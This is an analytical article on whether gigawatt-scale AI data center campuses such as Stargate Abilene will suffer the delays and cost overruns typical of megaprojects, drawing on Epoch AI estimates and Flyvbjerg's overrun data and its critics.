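# AI data center buildouts and the delays, cost overruns and lock-in of megaprojects

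## What a gigawatt AI campus is and how an overrun is measured

An AI campus is one data center building, or several neighboring ones, that a company runs as a single site for AI chips. The largest can draw a gigawatt (GW) of electricity or more, roughly the demand of a million American homes, and cost tens of billions of dollars. Dams, railways and nuclear plants on that scale tend to finish late and over budget, and they are hard to stop once their owners have spent a lot of money on them. AI campuses might avoid these problems because they consist of near-identical buildings that open one at a time, and because most of the money goes into computers rather than construction.

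Many forecasts of AI progress rest on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Training compute for the most advanced models grows about fivefold a year, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. (Epoch AI is a research institute that tracks the industry through satellite images and permits, and it also sells custom research and advisory services.) The record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI's running data collection, *AI data centers*. Anyone who extends that curve to 2028 assumes that builders will stay roughly on schedule. If every record-setting site opened a year late, the largest site running at any time would have about three-tenths of the capacity the curve predicts. A company that has signed leases and loans for a campus may also find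 it hard to slow down, even if it later wants to.

### The parts of a campus and the companies behind it

The campus at Abilene, Texas, the first site of OpenAI's Stargate project, is a useful example because so much about it is public. It has eight buildings with a total of 32 data halls, according to *Kirkland Advises Blue Owl on $15 Billion Data Center Development* (2025), the law firm Kirkland & Ellis' notice of the deal that financed the campus. Each building has room for about 50,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. A rack of these chips is a little over two meters tall, holds 72 of them and uses more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data center.

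Fans cannot remove that much heat, so a liquid coolant flows through metal plates on the chips and passes its heat to water, which carries it to chillers outside the building. Abilene's chillers blow air over refrigerator coils and recirculate the water, which saves water but uses more electricity than evaporating it would. The campus gets its electricity from on-site gas turbines, which can generate about 300 megawatts (MW), and from the Texas grid, through substations. Builders like on-site power because they don't have to wait years for a grid connection. A powered shell is a building with a finished exterior, utility power and fiber, but its interior, including the cooling, has not been fitted out, so it cannot yet be used to train AI models.

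Crusoe develops, builds and operates the site. A joint venture of Crusoe, the asset manager Blue Owl and the investment firm Primary Digital Infrastructure funds the buildings (Crusoe, 2025), with construction loans arranged by JPMorgan Chase. The whole campus is leased long-term to a tenant that Kirkland & Ellis describes only as a Fortune 100 hyperscaler, meaning one of the largest cloud companies. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* lists the cloud company Oracle as the owner of the chips and the AI lab OpenAI as their user.

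Other campuses divide the work differently. Amazon owns the chips at New Carlisle, Indiana, and Anthropic uses them. In Milam County, Texas, a subsidiary of the investment company SoftBank is building another Stargate site, and SoftBank itself plans to own the hardware, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate*. The terms between lab and cloud company are often secret. Delays are hard to measure because each party has its own contract and its own definition of when the job is done. For example, Crusoe can finish a building on schedule while OpenAI waits months for working chips inside it.

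### What a gigawatt measures

Companies quote the size of a campus as either IT power or facility power, and do not always say which. IT power is the most that the servers and network equipment can draw combined. Facility power covers the whole site, including cooling, lighting and electrical losses, and is usually 20–50% higher. For one Abilene building, Epoch AI estimates 103 MW of IT power, and Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives 147 MW of facility power, based on a comparison of six sources. Eight buildings therefore total about 1.2 GW of facility power but only 824 MW of IT power, which is short of a gigawatt.

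Server power is a narrower unit that leaves out the network switches between servers and the machines that manage them. Epoch AI derives three multipliers from Nvidia's reference designs: 1.53 from the AI chips to the servers that hold them, 1.14 from servers to all IT equipment, and 1.4 from IT equipment to the whole facility. Their product is 2.44, so only about 410 MW of each gigawatt a site can draw reaches the AI chips. These figures are all peak capacities, and Epoch AI estimates that average consumption is 60–80% of capacity because of idle time and maintenance.

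Forecasters care about computing capacity, which power indicates only roughly. The usual unit is the H100-equivalent, which is the number of Nvidia H100 chips, a 2022 model, that would have the same peak speed. New Carlisle has more IT power than Abilene (1,037 MW against 824 MW) but less computing capacity (818,000 H100-equivalents against 1,019,000), because Amazon fills New Carlisle with its own Trainium chips, while Oracle buys Nvidia chips for Abilene.

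The cost of a gigawatt also depends on the unit. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (November 2025) gave a typical capital cost of $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, with $30 billion for IT hardware and $14 billion for the building, its electrical and cooling equipment, labor and land. The total was closer to $30 billion per gigawatt of facility power. By December 2026, Epoch AI was quoting $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, with $26 billion for computing equipment and $12 billion for construction. This appears to be the old estimate in a new unit rather than a fall in costs, since dividing $44 billion by 1.14, the ratio of total IT power to server power, gives $38.6 billion.

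Epoch AI calculates its costs for named campuses by multiplying estimated power by the same rate, not by adding up invoices. In October 2026 it lowered its projection for Abilene from 843 to 824 MW, which reduced the projected cost from $31.9 billion to $31.2 billion without any actual saving, according to its *AI data centers updates*. Such figures are useful for comparing sites, but they cannot show whether a site went over budget.

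Cost comparisons can also mislead when the figures differ in scope. A more detailed cost model from Epoch AI, for a typical 1 GW site, covers servers, buildings, substations, fiber and land, but assumes that the grid supplies all the power. A campus with its own gas plant would probably cost more, and the difference would be weak evidence of poor management.

### From announcement to energized capacity

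The public usually first hears of a campus through a press release, often before anyone has secured the electricity. The developer then has to get permits and a commitment from the power company, which commits in steps. Dominion Energy, the main utility in Virginia, begins with an engineering letter, which funds a study of 9 to 12 months. The study tells the customer what equipment the site needs, what it will cost and when power could flow. The customer may then walk away, and Dominion does not count the project as firm demand. Next come a construction letter and then an agreement for electrical service. At the end of 2024, Dominion had about 40 GW of data center capacity under contract. According to Data Center Dynamics, a trade publication, 26 GW of that was at the engineering-letter stage and only 9 GW had service agreements.

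The gap between proposed and operating projects is even wider in Texas. ERCOT, which runs most of the state's grid, separates projects with permission to switch on from those it has observed drawing power. Its *Large Load Interconnection Status Update* (2026) defines both categories. In April 2026, large power users of every kind had asked for 445.8 GW through 2033, according to Data Center Frontier's *ERCOT Puts Texas AI Megawatts to the Test*. ERCOT had received no studies for 321 GW of that. Another 3.2 GW had permission to switch on but was not yet operating, and 5.9 GW, or 1.3% of the total, was energized. Many of the other projects will surely never be built, so it would make no sense to call them late.

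Workers clear land, pour foundations, put up steel and close the roof, then install the chillers, electrical equipment, racks and network. Epoch AI assumes 150 days from a finished roof to first operation, and longer where cooling or power is missing. The last steps are hard to see from the air. Epoch AI at one point counted four Abilene buildings as operational, with about 0.6 GW of facility power. It cut its estimate to 0.3 GW after Oracle posted on April 22, 2026 that 200 MW was running, which is the IT power of two buildings. Some companies call a site "operational" from the day it draws power, and others from the day its computing clusters come online.

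A headline such as "1 GW in 2026" may mean that a utility has agreed to serve a gigawatt, that work has begun on a campus that will reach a gigawatt in 2028, or that the first building of such a campus will open in 2026. Only the strictest reading means a gigawatt of energized capacity, with power and working equipment in place. Even then, the gigawatt may be the power for the whole facility, with about 700 MW of it for the computers.

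Shackelford, a Stargate site 20 kilometers from Abilene, shows how much these readings can differ. Its developer, Vantage, plans ten buildings with 1.4 GW of IT power. It gave late 2026 as the delivery date for the first building, meaning the day it hands that building to its tenant, before full operation. A reporter could honestly write "1.4 GW campus, delivery in 2026", yet in April 2026 Epoch AI expected the whole site in late 2028. No IT power was online there in July 2026, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford*.

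### The overrun and its baseline

An overrun compares what happened with what someone expected:

overrun = (actual − baseline) / baseline

An overrun is measured against a baseline, which is a dated estimate of cost or duration. A project that took 15 months against a baseline of 12 has an overrun of 25%. Choosing the baseline is harder than calculating the overrun, because a large project accumulates many estimates before it is finished and they rarely agree.

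In a hypothetical example, an AI lab announces in January 2025 that the buildings of a new campus will be complete in January 2027, 24 months later. The developer spends nine months arranging loans and a grid connection, then signs a construction contract in October 2025 that gives the builder 21 months, until July 2027. The builder hands over the last building that month. The campus took 30 months instead of the announced 24, an overrun of 25%, but the overrun against the contract is zero. If the lab then needs another three months to get the chips working, a forecaster who read "complete" as "running" in 2025 would count 33 months, an overrun of 37.5%, while the overrun against the contract would still be zero.

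All of these figures are correct. The contract is the fair baseline for judging the builder, but it is nearly useless for a forecast of training compute, because the nine months that passed before it was signed delay the chips as much as nine months of bad weather would. A forecaster has to measure the delay from the date used in the forecast to the date the chips work.

Abilene is a real example, though there the later promise was stricter. Crusoe (2024) announced the first two buildings in October 2024, with delivery "in 2025", as reprinted by TipRanks. In May 2025, Crusoe expected to energize them in the first half of that year. Epoch AI estimates that the second building was fully operational around December 24, 2025. If "energized" meant fully operational, Crusoe met the first target by a week and missed the second by almost six months. But Crusoe may have met both, because "energized"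 may have meant only that the buildings had power, which can happen well before all the chips run.

Cost baselines shift even faster, because chip and memory prices do. In June 2026 Bernstein, a brokerage that sells research and recommends Nvidia's shares, estimated that a data center with Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips would cost about $47 billion per gigawatt, as 卜 reported in *英伟达数据中心成本大涨，这笔账对科技巨头还划算吗?*. Four months later its estimates ranged from $34.6 billion to $39.5 billion, with Vera Rubin at the top, according to 金融界's *伯恩斯坦：1GW数据中心资本开支约346亿至395亿美元* (2026). The analysts had changed their assumptions about memory and storage and cut their estimate for one rack from $9.1 million to $7.52 million. A Vera Rubin campus that ended up costing $42 billion per gigawatt would be 11% below the June estimate and 6% above the October one.

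The baseline must also describe the same project as the final cost. Crusoe's joint venture was worth $3.4 billion in October 2024 and $15 billion in May 2025. Applying the formula to those two sums gives a meaningless overrun of 341%, because the first was for two buildings and the second for eight. The increase per building is about 10%, and even that is not an overrun, because both sums were planned funding, not final costs.

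The formula does not show what caused a real overrun. Research on large projects has identified three possible causes, which are easy to confuse. Optimism bias is an unintended tendency to expect lower costs, shorter schedules or larger benefits than actually occur. Strategic misrepresentation is deliberately understating cost or time, or overstating benefits, to win approval, money or position. A selection effect can cause an overrun without bias or deceit. If a company makes honest but imprecise estimates for ten sites and builds on the one that looks cheapest, it will tend to pick a site whose estimate was too low by chance.

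## How far megaprojects overrun, and how sure the figures are

Bent Flyvbjerg, a Danish researcher who led a megaproject research center at Oxford and now works at the IT University of Copenhagen, has the largest collection of data on how big projects turn out. "Megaproject" usually means a project that costs more than $1 billion and takes several years. Flyvbjerg's figures have influenced public policy in several countries, and their reliability affects how useful they are for assessing AI campuses.

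### What the database contains

Flyvbjerg and his team began with transport projects in the 1990s, because he found that nobody had compiled data on how often they turned out as promised. After five years the team had data on 258 projects. Final costs averaged 28% above the estimates overall, 45% for rail, 34% for bridges and tunnels, and 20% for roads. By 2023, when Flyvbjerg and the journalist Dan Gardner published *How Big Things Get Done*, the collection included more than 16,000 projects of many kinds. Jakobsen and Mortensen put the total at more than 23,000 in *For lidt ”skin in the game” i offentlige megaprojekter* (September 2026), a Danish interview with Flyvbjerg.

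The most detailed recent figures come from *Towards a Theory of Modular Natives* by Flyvbjerg, Budzier and Christodoulou (2026). They were able to compare estimated and actual costs, adjusted for inflation, for 11,011 projects of 23 types in 126 countries. The estimates date from the final investment decision, when the owner formally agrees to build. They took the costs from project owners' accounts, auditors' reports, official documents and academic studies, and excluded newspaper articles, interviews and questionnaires.

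The most quoted results are from the 2023 book. Only 8.5% of projects met both their budget and their schedule, and 0.5% also delivered the promised benefits, according to the long extracts that Friedemann reprints in *Why large projects fail. Especially Renewable Energy*. Flyvbjerg's "iron law of megaprojects" is that they repeatedly cost more, finish later and deliver less than their planners promised.

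So 91.5% of projects went over budget, over schedule or both. The share that went over budget can be much lower, and in the June 2026 sample it was 51% (5,596 of 11,011 projects). If that sample resembles the one in the book, about 40% of all projects stay within budget but finish late. The two samples may differ, since the team has cost data for many projects whose schedules it lacks. Outsiders can't check because the database isn't public.

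*A Hetero-functional Graph Theory Perspective of Engineering Management of Mega-Projects* (2025) repeats an older, bleaker version of the claim, in which about one project in ten meets its budget, one in ten its schedule and one in ten its promised benefits, so about one in a thousand does all three. Multiplying the three rates is valid only if they are independent, and they aren't, because projects that go over budget also tend to finish late. The same multiplication would mean that 1% of projects meet both budget and schedule, but the book's figure is 8.5%.

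### Cost overruns by type of project

The June 2026 figures differ enormously between types. These six have something in common with an AI campus or its power supply:

| Type | Projects | Mean cost overrun | Share more than 50% over budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar power | 41 | 1% | 2% |
| Electricity transmission | 50 | 8% | 4% |
| Fossil-fuel power | 136 | 18% | 15% |
| Buildings | 186 | 58% | 28% |
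| IT | 5,360 | 73% | 18% |
| Nuclear power | 196 | 120% | 55% |

The appendix of the 2023 book covers 25 project types and repeats the mean overruns for solar and nuclear power. Outside these six types, the highest mean overruns are for nuclear waste storage (233%) and the Olympic Games (157%).

The category names can mislead anyone choosing a comparison for AI campuses. "Buildings" includes museums, concert halls and skyscrapers, which have little in common with a row of identical data halls. "IT" mostly means software for tasks such as managing supply chains or personnel, and few of those projects were large.

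Some of the samples are also small. The 2% for solar power is one project out of 41, and its 95% confidence interval reaches almost 13%. That is enough evidence to reasonably conclude that solar farms do much better than nuclear plants, which have more than half of their 196 projects in the last column, but not that they do better than transmission lines.

A single average cost overrun for all megaprojects means very little. strategy+business' *Why do large projects go over budget?* repeats the book's mean of 62%. Weighting the 23 types in the June 2026 sample by their number of projects gives 51%, and leaving out IT lowers this to 31%. The average depends heavily on how many IT projects the team happened to collect, and most of those were far too small to be megaprojects.

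### The fat tail

Overruns have a fat tail, which means that extreme ones are far more common than a bell curve implies. In *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (2022), Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues examined this in 5,392 IT projects completed between 2002 and 2014, and had both estimated and actual costs for 4,677 of them. On average, projects cost 1.8 times their estimates, but the median project cost almost exactly its estimate, and projects went under budget about as often as over.

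The project with the largest overrun was a small piece of workflow software that was budgeted at $1,500 and cost $425,000, about 280 times its estimate. Because the mean weights all 4,677 projects equally, regardless of size, this one adds about six percentage points to the mean overrun. Its overrun would be practically impossible on a bell curve with the same mean and standard deviation, where it would be 33 standard deviations above the mean.

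The book's figures for IT projects show that the mean overrun can be a very poor guide for planning. In its database, 18% of IT projects went more than 50% over budget, and their average overrun was 447%. Those projects alone add about 80 percentage points (0.18 × 447) to the mean for all IT projects. The mean is only 73%, so the other 82% of projects must have finished about 9% under budget on average. A manager who set aside an extra 73% for every IT project would have too much money about four times out of five, and in the remaining cases the average overrun would be about six times the reserve.

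Nuclear projects usually run far over budget, whereas IT projects do so only occasionally. In nuclear power, 55% of projects went more than 50% over budget, and those projects averaged 204% over. By the same arithmetic, the remaining 45% averaged about 17% over.

The IT study also fitted a curve to the tail. Among the projects that cost more than twice their estimate, of which there were 495, the share that cost more than *x* times the estimate was roughly

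(*x* / 2)^−1.3

The formula predicts that 41% of those projects cost more than four times the estimate, 12% more than ten times and 5% more than twenty times. Each doubling of the threshold removes about 59% of the remaining projects, whatever the starting threshold. With a bell curve, each doubling would remove a larger share than the last, and soon almost no projects would be left. The data had even more projects above ten times the estimate than the formula predicts.

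A curve this flat has no finite variance, so a standard deviation calculated from past projects is a poor guide to the next one. Flyvbjerg and colleagues found that for parts of the extreme tail, the mean isn't finite either. *The Uniqueness of IT Cost Risk*, which compares the same 23 project types, reaches the stronger conclusion that IT as a whole has no finite mean and is the only type without one. Without a finite mean, the sample average would never settle as more projects were added, because sooner or later another extreme overrun would pull it up again. But the infinite mean is a property of the fitted curve. A company would cancel a real project, or go bankrupt, long before the cost became infinite, and the IT study left out canceled projects.

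Most of these IT projects were tiny, with a median estimate of $0.7 million and a maximum of about $594 million. A comparison of three size groups found no significant difference between the tails, but even the largest group was far below the cost of an AI campus. The Olympics are closer in scale. *The Oxford Olympics Study 2024* (Budzier and Flyvbjerg, 2024) found a mean overrun of 159% and a median of 118% for 23 Games. Much of the gap between the two figures comes from Montreal 1976, which went 720% over budget; without it the mean would be 134%. The median Games still cost more than twice its budget, so a few extreme cases don't explain the overall record.

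### Schedules and benefits

For forecasts of training compute, delays matter more than costs, but much less is known about them. The June 2026 paper lists cost overruns by project type but has no such list for delays. The IT study had schedule data for only 962 of its 5,392 projects.

The available data suggest that schedules overrun by a smaller percentage than costs. On average, nuclear plants took 65% longer and cost 120% more than planned. The James Webb Space Telescope took 19 years instead of 12, or 58% longer, and went 450% over budget. The Sydney Opera House took 14 years instead of five and cost 15 times its estimate. The telescope and the opera house are famous because they went wrong, so they show only how far apart schedule and cost overruns can be.

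Delays in IT projects also have a fat tail, though it is thinner than the tail for costs. Of the projects that took more than twice as long as planned, the fitted curve implies that about 20% took more than four times as long. The corresponding share for costs was 41%. A smaller study by Little, which Flyvbjerg and colleagues describe, covered 106 software projects at one company. On average they took twice as long as planned, and the worst overran by close to 700%.

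A plausible reason for the difference is that late projects can often recover some time by hiring more people or paying for faster delivery, which turns part of the delay into extra cost. If AI companies do this, their campuses could open nearly on time but well over budget.

Benefits are even harder to measure. In the main study, published in 2021, Flyvbjerg and the statistician Dirk Bester used 2,062 public projects of eight types in 104 countries, according to Conversable Economist's *Infrastructure Projects History of Understated Costs and Overstated Benefits* (2021). They compared forecast demand, such as passenger numbers on a new railway, with actual demand in the first year of operation. From these comparisons and the projects' cost overruns, they concluded that conventional forecasts typically overstate the ratio of benefits to costs by 50–200%, depending on the type of project.

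The closest equivalent for an AI campus would be how much of its computing capacity customers use in the first year. First-year demand is a crude measure of a railway's value over a century, but it might suit AI chips better because they lose value quickly.

### The dispute over the data

In a 2018 article in a transport journal, two construction researchers, Peter Love and Dominic Ahiaga-Dagbui, called some of Flyvbjerg's findings "myths" and "fake news". They objected to his choice of baseline, his sample, his reliance on data that other researchers had collected, and the lack of outside access to his database. Flyvbjerg and 13 co-authors replied in the same journal with *Five Things You Should Know about Cost Overrun* (Flyvbjerg, Ansar and colleagues, 2018). Their reply is nearly as ill-tempered as the original article, but they concede some important points.

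The disagreement over the baseline is the easiest to settle. Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui wanted to measure overruns from the budget when contracts are signed, which is later than the decision to build and usually gives a smaller overrun. Flyvbjerg and colleagues accept that baseline for judging contractors, but they use the budget at the decision to build because they want to know whether the people who approved the project had accurate information.

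Even measuring from the budget at the decision to build may understate overruns, because politicians or executives often commit themselves to a project at a lower estimate, well before the official vote. Flyvbjerg and colleagues say overruns measured from that earlier point are typically much larger.

The critics were right that the sample isn't representative, and Flyvbjerg's team had said so itself in 2002. The team includes every project for which it considers the data reliable, rather than a random selection. It argues that the resulting bias makes overruns look too small, because well-run organizations keep better records and managers of disastrous projects have reasons to hide theirs. In the IT study, for example, only 29 of the 367 firms the researchers approached agreed to share data.

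This argument is plausible, but nobody has measured the size of the bias. Some of it could be in the opposite direction, because auditors and academics may be more likely to write about projects that went badly. Flyvbjerg and colleagues tested whether their results differed by type of source and report that they didn't. This is reassuring, but outsiders can't repeat the test.

The 2018 reply also makes the weak argument that any sample is large enough once the results are statistically significant. Significance makes it unlikely that the pattern arose by chance, but the results can still be biased by which projects the sample leaves out.

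Pooling results from earlier studies is normal practice, and the team says it checked each study's methods before including it. The secrecy of the data is a more serious problem. Flyvbjerg and colleagues agree that the data should ideally be public but say that many owners share them only under non-disclosure agreements. Flyvbjerg also advises governments and companies on their projects, and his group uses the database to make forecasts for clients, so it has a professional interest in the database's reputation. Readers therefore have to trust the team about which projects it included and how it chose among several possible estimates for each, though none of this makes the figures wrong.

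Other data suggest how much those choices matter. In the transport projects that Flyvbjerg's team studied, 86% went over budget, with a mean overrun of 28%. Love's own earlier study found that 55 of 58 Australian transport projects, or 95%, went over budget, even with the later baseline. The Grattan Institute, an Australian think tank, collected data on 51 projects by hand and found that 65% went over, by a mean of 52%. It also used a consultancy's database of 542 projects, of which only 34% went over, with a mean overrun of 24%.

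According to Flyvbjerg and colleagues, the institute arrived at the last figure by assuming that projects with missing early estimates had no early overruns and by removing 56 extreme cases, a tenth of the projects. Excluding projects because their overruns are too large biases the figure downward. Still, the share of projects over budget ranges from 34% to 95% across these datasets, and the mean overrun ranges from 24% to 52%. The claim that "nine out of ten" projects go over budget is therefore much less secure than the claim that the average project does.

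Inflation can change the figures even more than the choice of sample. The mean overrun for the Olympics is 159% with inflation removed and 302% with it included. For Sarajevo 1984, the overrun was 118% with inflation removed and 1,257% with it included. Design changes also affect the figures. *Appendix A How Common Is Cost Overrun and Cost Growth?* points out that a project with a large overrun is almost never quite the project that its owner first priced. Part of the extra money may have paid for something that wasn't in the original plan. For example, a campus owner who switches to a more expensive chip halfway through would report a cost overrun but get a faster computer.

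In a more recent and milder critique, *Forecast Errors and Welfare Conclusions Based on the Flyvbjerg Database* (2024), the University College London economist Timo Välilä accepts the database as evidence of large and systematic forecasting errors. But he objects to the further conclusion that many of the projects wasted money and should never have gone ahead. The database covers construction costs but not the cost of running the asset for decades. It also uses first-year demand as a stand-in for all later benefits and leaves out wider effects on the economy.

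Suppose a railway costs 40% more than planned and attracts 30% fewer passengers. Its ratio of benefits to costs is then 0.7 / 1.4, or half the forecast ratio. If planners had expected $3 of benefits for every dollar spent, the railway still returns $1.50 and was worth building, but if they had expected $1.50, it returns 75 cents and was a mistake. The database contains the forecast errors but not the forecast value of the benefits, so it can't be used to distinguish between the two cases. Välilä similarly concluded from simulations that even with errors as large as those in the database, it is far from certain that the projects destroyed value.

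Likewise, an AI campus could go 50% over budget and still be very profitable if demand for computing stayed high, or come in on budget and lose a lot of money if demand collapsed.

The strongest finding is that costs exceed estimates on average. The mean overrun is positive for all 23 project types in the June 2026 sample, and the Australian datasets also show average overruns, including one that the critics prefer. The ranking of types also looks solid at its extremes. A separate study of power projects, which Grist describes in *Wind and solar are much less financially risky than other power projects*, found that overruns were largest for dams and nuclear plants, smaller for fossil-fuel plants and smallest for wind and solar farms. The two rankings may share some projects, however, because Flyvbjerg's team draws on published studies.

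The evidence for a fat tail is convincing for IT, where the sample is large, and for types such as nuclear power, where severe overruns are too common to be due to chance. The exact mean overruns are much less certain, particularly for types with a few dozen projects or a very fat tail. The iron law is too strong if it means that almost every big project exceeds its budget, since about half of the projects in the team's own sample did not.

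### Private and public projects

Companies are paying for most AI campuses, while much of the evidence on megaprojects comes from government projects. In the September 2026 interview, Flyvbjerg said that poor preparation is probably a somewhat bigger problem in the public sector. Public decision-makers don't risk their own money and are rarely held to account, and some projects are so risky or unprofitable that only a government would build them. Social Science Space's *What You Should Know About Megaprojects and Why* (2023), which summarizes one of his earlier papers, adds that banks and private investors may prevent some overruns by examining a project's finances closely before funding it.

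In the IT study, private projects cost 1.4 times their estimates on average, and public ones 2.1 times. The median private project came in about 10% under budget, while the median public project was on budget. This seems to support Flyvbjerg's view, but selection bias may explain some of the difference. The private data came mainly from the small minority of firms that agreed to take part, and a firm with embarrassing results could decline. The researchers got the public data largely through freedom of information requests, which US agencies have a legal duty to answer.

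Private ownership also did little to prevent extreme overruns. The project that cost 280 times its estimate was private, and the worst public one cost 240 times its estimate. The researchers found no significant difference between the tails of the data from firms and from US agencies.

Large cost overruns also occur in mining and in oil and gas, where companies build most projects, though many oil companies belong to governments. The mean overrun was 27% for mining and 31% for oil and gas, about twice the 15% for roads, which governments usually build. Nearly a fifth of the oil and gas projects went more than 50% over budget, although their owners had strong financial reasons to avoid it.

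## Why project forecasts come out too optimistic

Oil and mining companies usually pay for their own overruns, yet their estimates are too low on average. Random mistakes alone wouldn't produce that result if companies built every project they priced, because overestimates would offset underestimates. The main explanations are the planning fallacy, strategic misrepresentation and the selection effect. A forecaster would learn a lot from AI companies' confidential schedules if executives are exaggerating in public, but those schedules are no more reliable than press releases if executives are fooling themselves.

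### The planning fallacy

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky coined the term "planning fallacy" for a form of optimism bias, the tendency to underestimate how long one's own work will take even when one knows that similar work usually ran late. People tend to plan by imagining the steps of the project in front of them and adding up the time for each. Any single setback looks unlikely, so they leave it out, but a long project has many chances for something to go wrong. If a schedule has 20 steps and each has a 95% chance of finishing on time, the chance that all 20 do is 36%, assuming that delays are independent.

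Kahneman had made the mistake himself. In the 1970s he joined a team in Israel that was writing a school curriculum, and its members expected to need roughly two more years. Kahneman asked an expert on the team how long similar groups had taken. The expert recalled that about 40% had never finished and that the rest had needed seven to ten years. He hadn't used this knowledge in his own estimate, which was about as short as everyone else's. The team finished eight years later. In 2003 Kahneman and the business scholar Dan Lovallo argued that executives make the same mistake when they plan large investments.

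Data from real construction projects are harder to interpret. Eliasson (2024), in *Cost overruns of infrastructure projects*, tracked 292 Swedish road and rail projects through successive national investment plans. A project's estimated cost rose by almost 60% on average between its first entry in the plan and the point where it was ready to build. But for half of the projects, the estimate rose by 20% or less, and the most common change was close to zero. Eliasson, who works partly for the Swedish Transport Administration, which plans and builds these projects, infers that planners had estimated the most likely cost rather than the average cost.

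Budgeting for the most likely cost can by itself cause overruns, even if planners are realistic about every step. Suppose a project has an 80% chance of costing $100 million and a 20% chance of costing $200 million. Its most likely cost is $100 million, but its average cost is $120 million. A company that budgeted $100 million for each of fifty such projects would probably end up about 20% over budget in total.

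If the planning fallacy is the main cause of optimistic forecasts, forecasts should be too optimistic even when planners have no competitors to beat and no outside funder to impress. Confidential estimates should also be about as wrong as published ones, but outsiders can rarely check this. Flyvbjerg and colleagues nevertheless treat psychological bias, together with political bias, as the root cause of overruns. Eliasson thinks nobody knows whether optimism bias contributes much.

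### Strategic misrepresentation

A local politician who wants a railway, and can get the national government to pay for it, has a reason to submit a low estimate. A low estimate improves the railway's chances of approval, and taxpayers elsewhere will cover much of the overrun. The strategy works because governments rarely stop a project once construction has started.

Martin Wachs, an American planning scholar, interviewed forecasters in the 1980s. In one case, retold by Flyvbjerg and colleagues, a planner admitted to repeatedly raising the passenger forecast and lowering the cost forecast for an elected official who was competing for a federal grant. When the project did badly, the official told reporters that the staff seemed to have made a big mistake. More than a decade later Flyvbjerg, who had been Wachs's doctoral student, heard similar stories from other planners. One said that planners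 often know a budget is too low but find it hard to tell politicians, because high costs reduce the chances of national funding.

The interviews are good evidence that some planners falsify forecasts under pressure. But they can't show how much of the average overrun this explains, and planners whose forecasts failed have a reason to blame their bosses.

Flyvbjerg and colleagues also argue on statistical grounds that the cost estimates in their transport data were biased. If planners made only honest mistakes, they should overestimate costs about as often as they underestimate them. Underestimates were far more common, and the difference was much too large to be due to chance (p < 0.001). However, the data cover only projects that somebody decided to build, and unbiased estimates can produce the same pattern in such a sample.

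If misrepresentation were the main cause, estimates should be furthest below final costs where promoters compete for other people's money, and insiders should privately expect higher costs than they report. Sweden doesn't fit this theory well. The Transport Administration's early estimates were much too low, even though Eliasson argues that it has little to gain from low estimates because its budget depends on total infrastructure funding rather than on individual projects. However, the government sometimes orders the agency to include a project before anyone has assessed it properly, which gives outside promoters an opportunity to understate the cost.

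### The selection effect

Suppose a company is choosing between ten sites for one campus, each of which would cost 100 units to build. The company's estimates are unbiased but imprecise, and follow a bell curve around 100 with a standard deviation of 20. The company picks the site with the lowest estimate, which will be about 69 on average. The campus still costs 100, so its overrun is (100 − 69) / 69, or about 45%, even though nobody lied or was too optimistic. The nine rejected estimates average about 103, which is slightly too high, but nobody finds out because those sites are never built.

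The overrun is larger when there are more sites to choose from and when the estimates are less precise. With two sites, the lower estimate averages about 89 and the overrun is about 13%. With ten sites but a standard deviation of 10, the lowest estimate averages about 85 and the overrun is about 18%. Economists call a similar effect in auctions the winner's curse, because the bidder who most overestimates the value of the prize tends to win.

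Eliasson and Fosgerau (2013), in *Cost overruns and demand shortfalls*, proved a general version of this result. In their model, each project has an actual payoff *X* and a predicted payoff *Y*. Predictions are right on average across all candidates, so E(*Y* − *X*) = 0. A higher prediction makes approval more likely, although other things, such as politics, may also influence the decision. Among approved projects, the average error is then positive:

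E(*Y* − *X* | approved) > 0

Demanding a higher predicted payoff makes this error larger, because a project then needs more luck in its estimate to pass. Approved projects still have a higher actual payoff on average than the full pool of candidates, as long as better projects tend to get better predictions. A company could therefore regularly go over budget and still be choosing its sites well.

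To see how large the effect might be, Eliasson and Fosgerau took 461 road and rail proposals that had competed for a place in Sweden's 2010–2021 investment plan. They treated the listed costs and benefits as true, added random errors, and picked the 100 projects that then seemed to have the best ratio of benefits to costs. The chosen projects went about 15% over budget when the errors had a standard deviation of 30%, and about 30% over when it was 50%. Both results are within the 0–50% range of average overruns found in an earlier review of 21 studies.

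So selection could explain overruns of the usual size, but these simulations can't establish that it does. Their results depend on the assumed errors, and nobody knows what the rejected projects would have cost. The ten-site example is also an extreme case, because all its sites are equally good. If one site were much cheaper than the rest, the company would usually pick it despite errors in the estimates, and the overrun would be smaller. Errors that affect every site equally don't contribute to the effect. A worldwide transformer shortage, for example, would delay all ten sites without making any of them look better than the others.

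Eliasson and Fosgerau concluded that they had refuted Flyvbjerg's argument but had not shown his conclusion to be false, which seems right. Flyvbjerg and colleagues still repeated the argument five years later.

If selection is the main cause, overruns should be larger where companies reject more candidates, and a new estimate made after the choice should be right on average. The Swedish data fit the second prediction fairly well. Eliasson found that 276 projects finished between 2004 and 2022 cost on average only 4% more than estimated at the formal go-ahead, with a median overrun of 1%. Planners had chosen the projects before the go-ahead, usually years earlier, and had since re-estimated their costs. But early misrepresentation would produce much the same pattern if planners corrected the figures before construction.

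### Scope changes and technical problems

Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui, the construction researchers who criticized Flyvbjerg's data, think he blames bias too much. They argue that owners change a project's scope as they learn more about it, and that complex projects run into problems nobody could have priced at the start. Flyvbjerg and colleagues reply that these are causes but not root causes, because planners know that bad weather, difficult ground and scope changes are common and should have allowed for them in the estimate.

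This reply is convincing for weather and ground conditions, but less so for scope changes, since the extra money may buy a better project. Still, if owners nearly always add something, a forecaster should allow for that too. An AI campus planned three years ahead will probably need to accommodate a newer chip, perhaps with different power and cooling needs. Leaving no time to redesign for it would be a forecasting mistake, even if nobody could have predicted which chip it would be.

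Some scope changes happen because a project has become hard to cancel. Eliasson writes that managers then have little reason to look for savings, and that landowners and municipalities whose cooperation they need can demand expensive extras. Swedish planning documents usually list, at best, what planners added or removed, and rarely what each change cost, so nobody can tell how much of the cost increase came from scope changes and how much from bad estimates.

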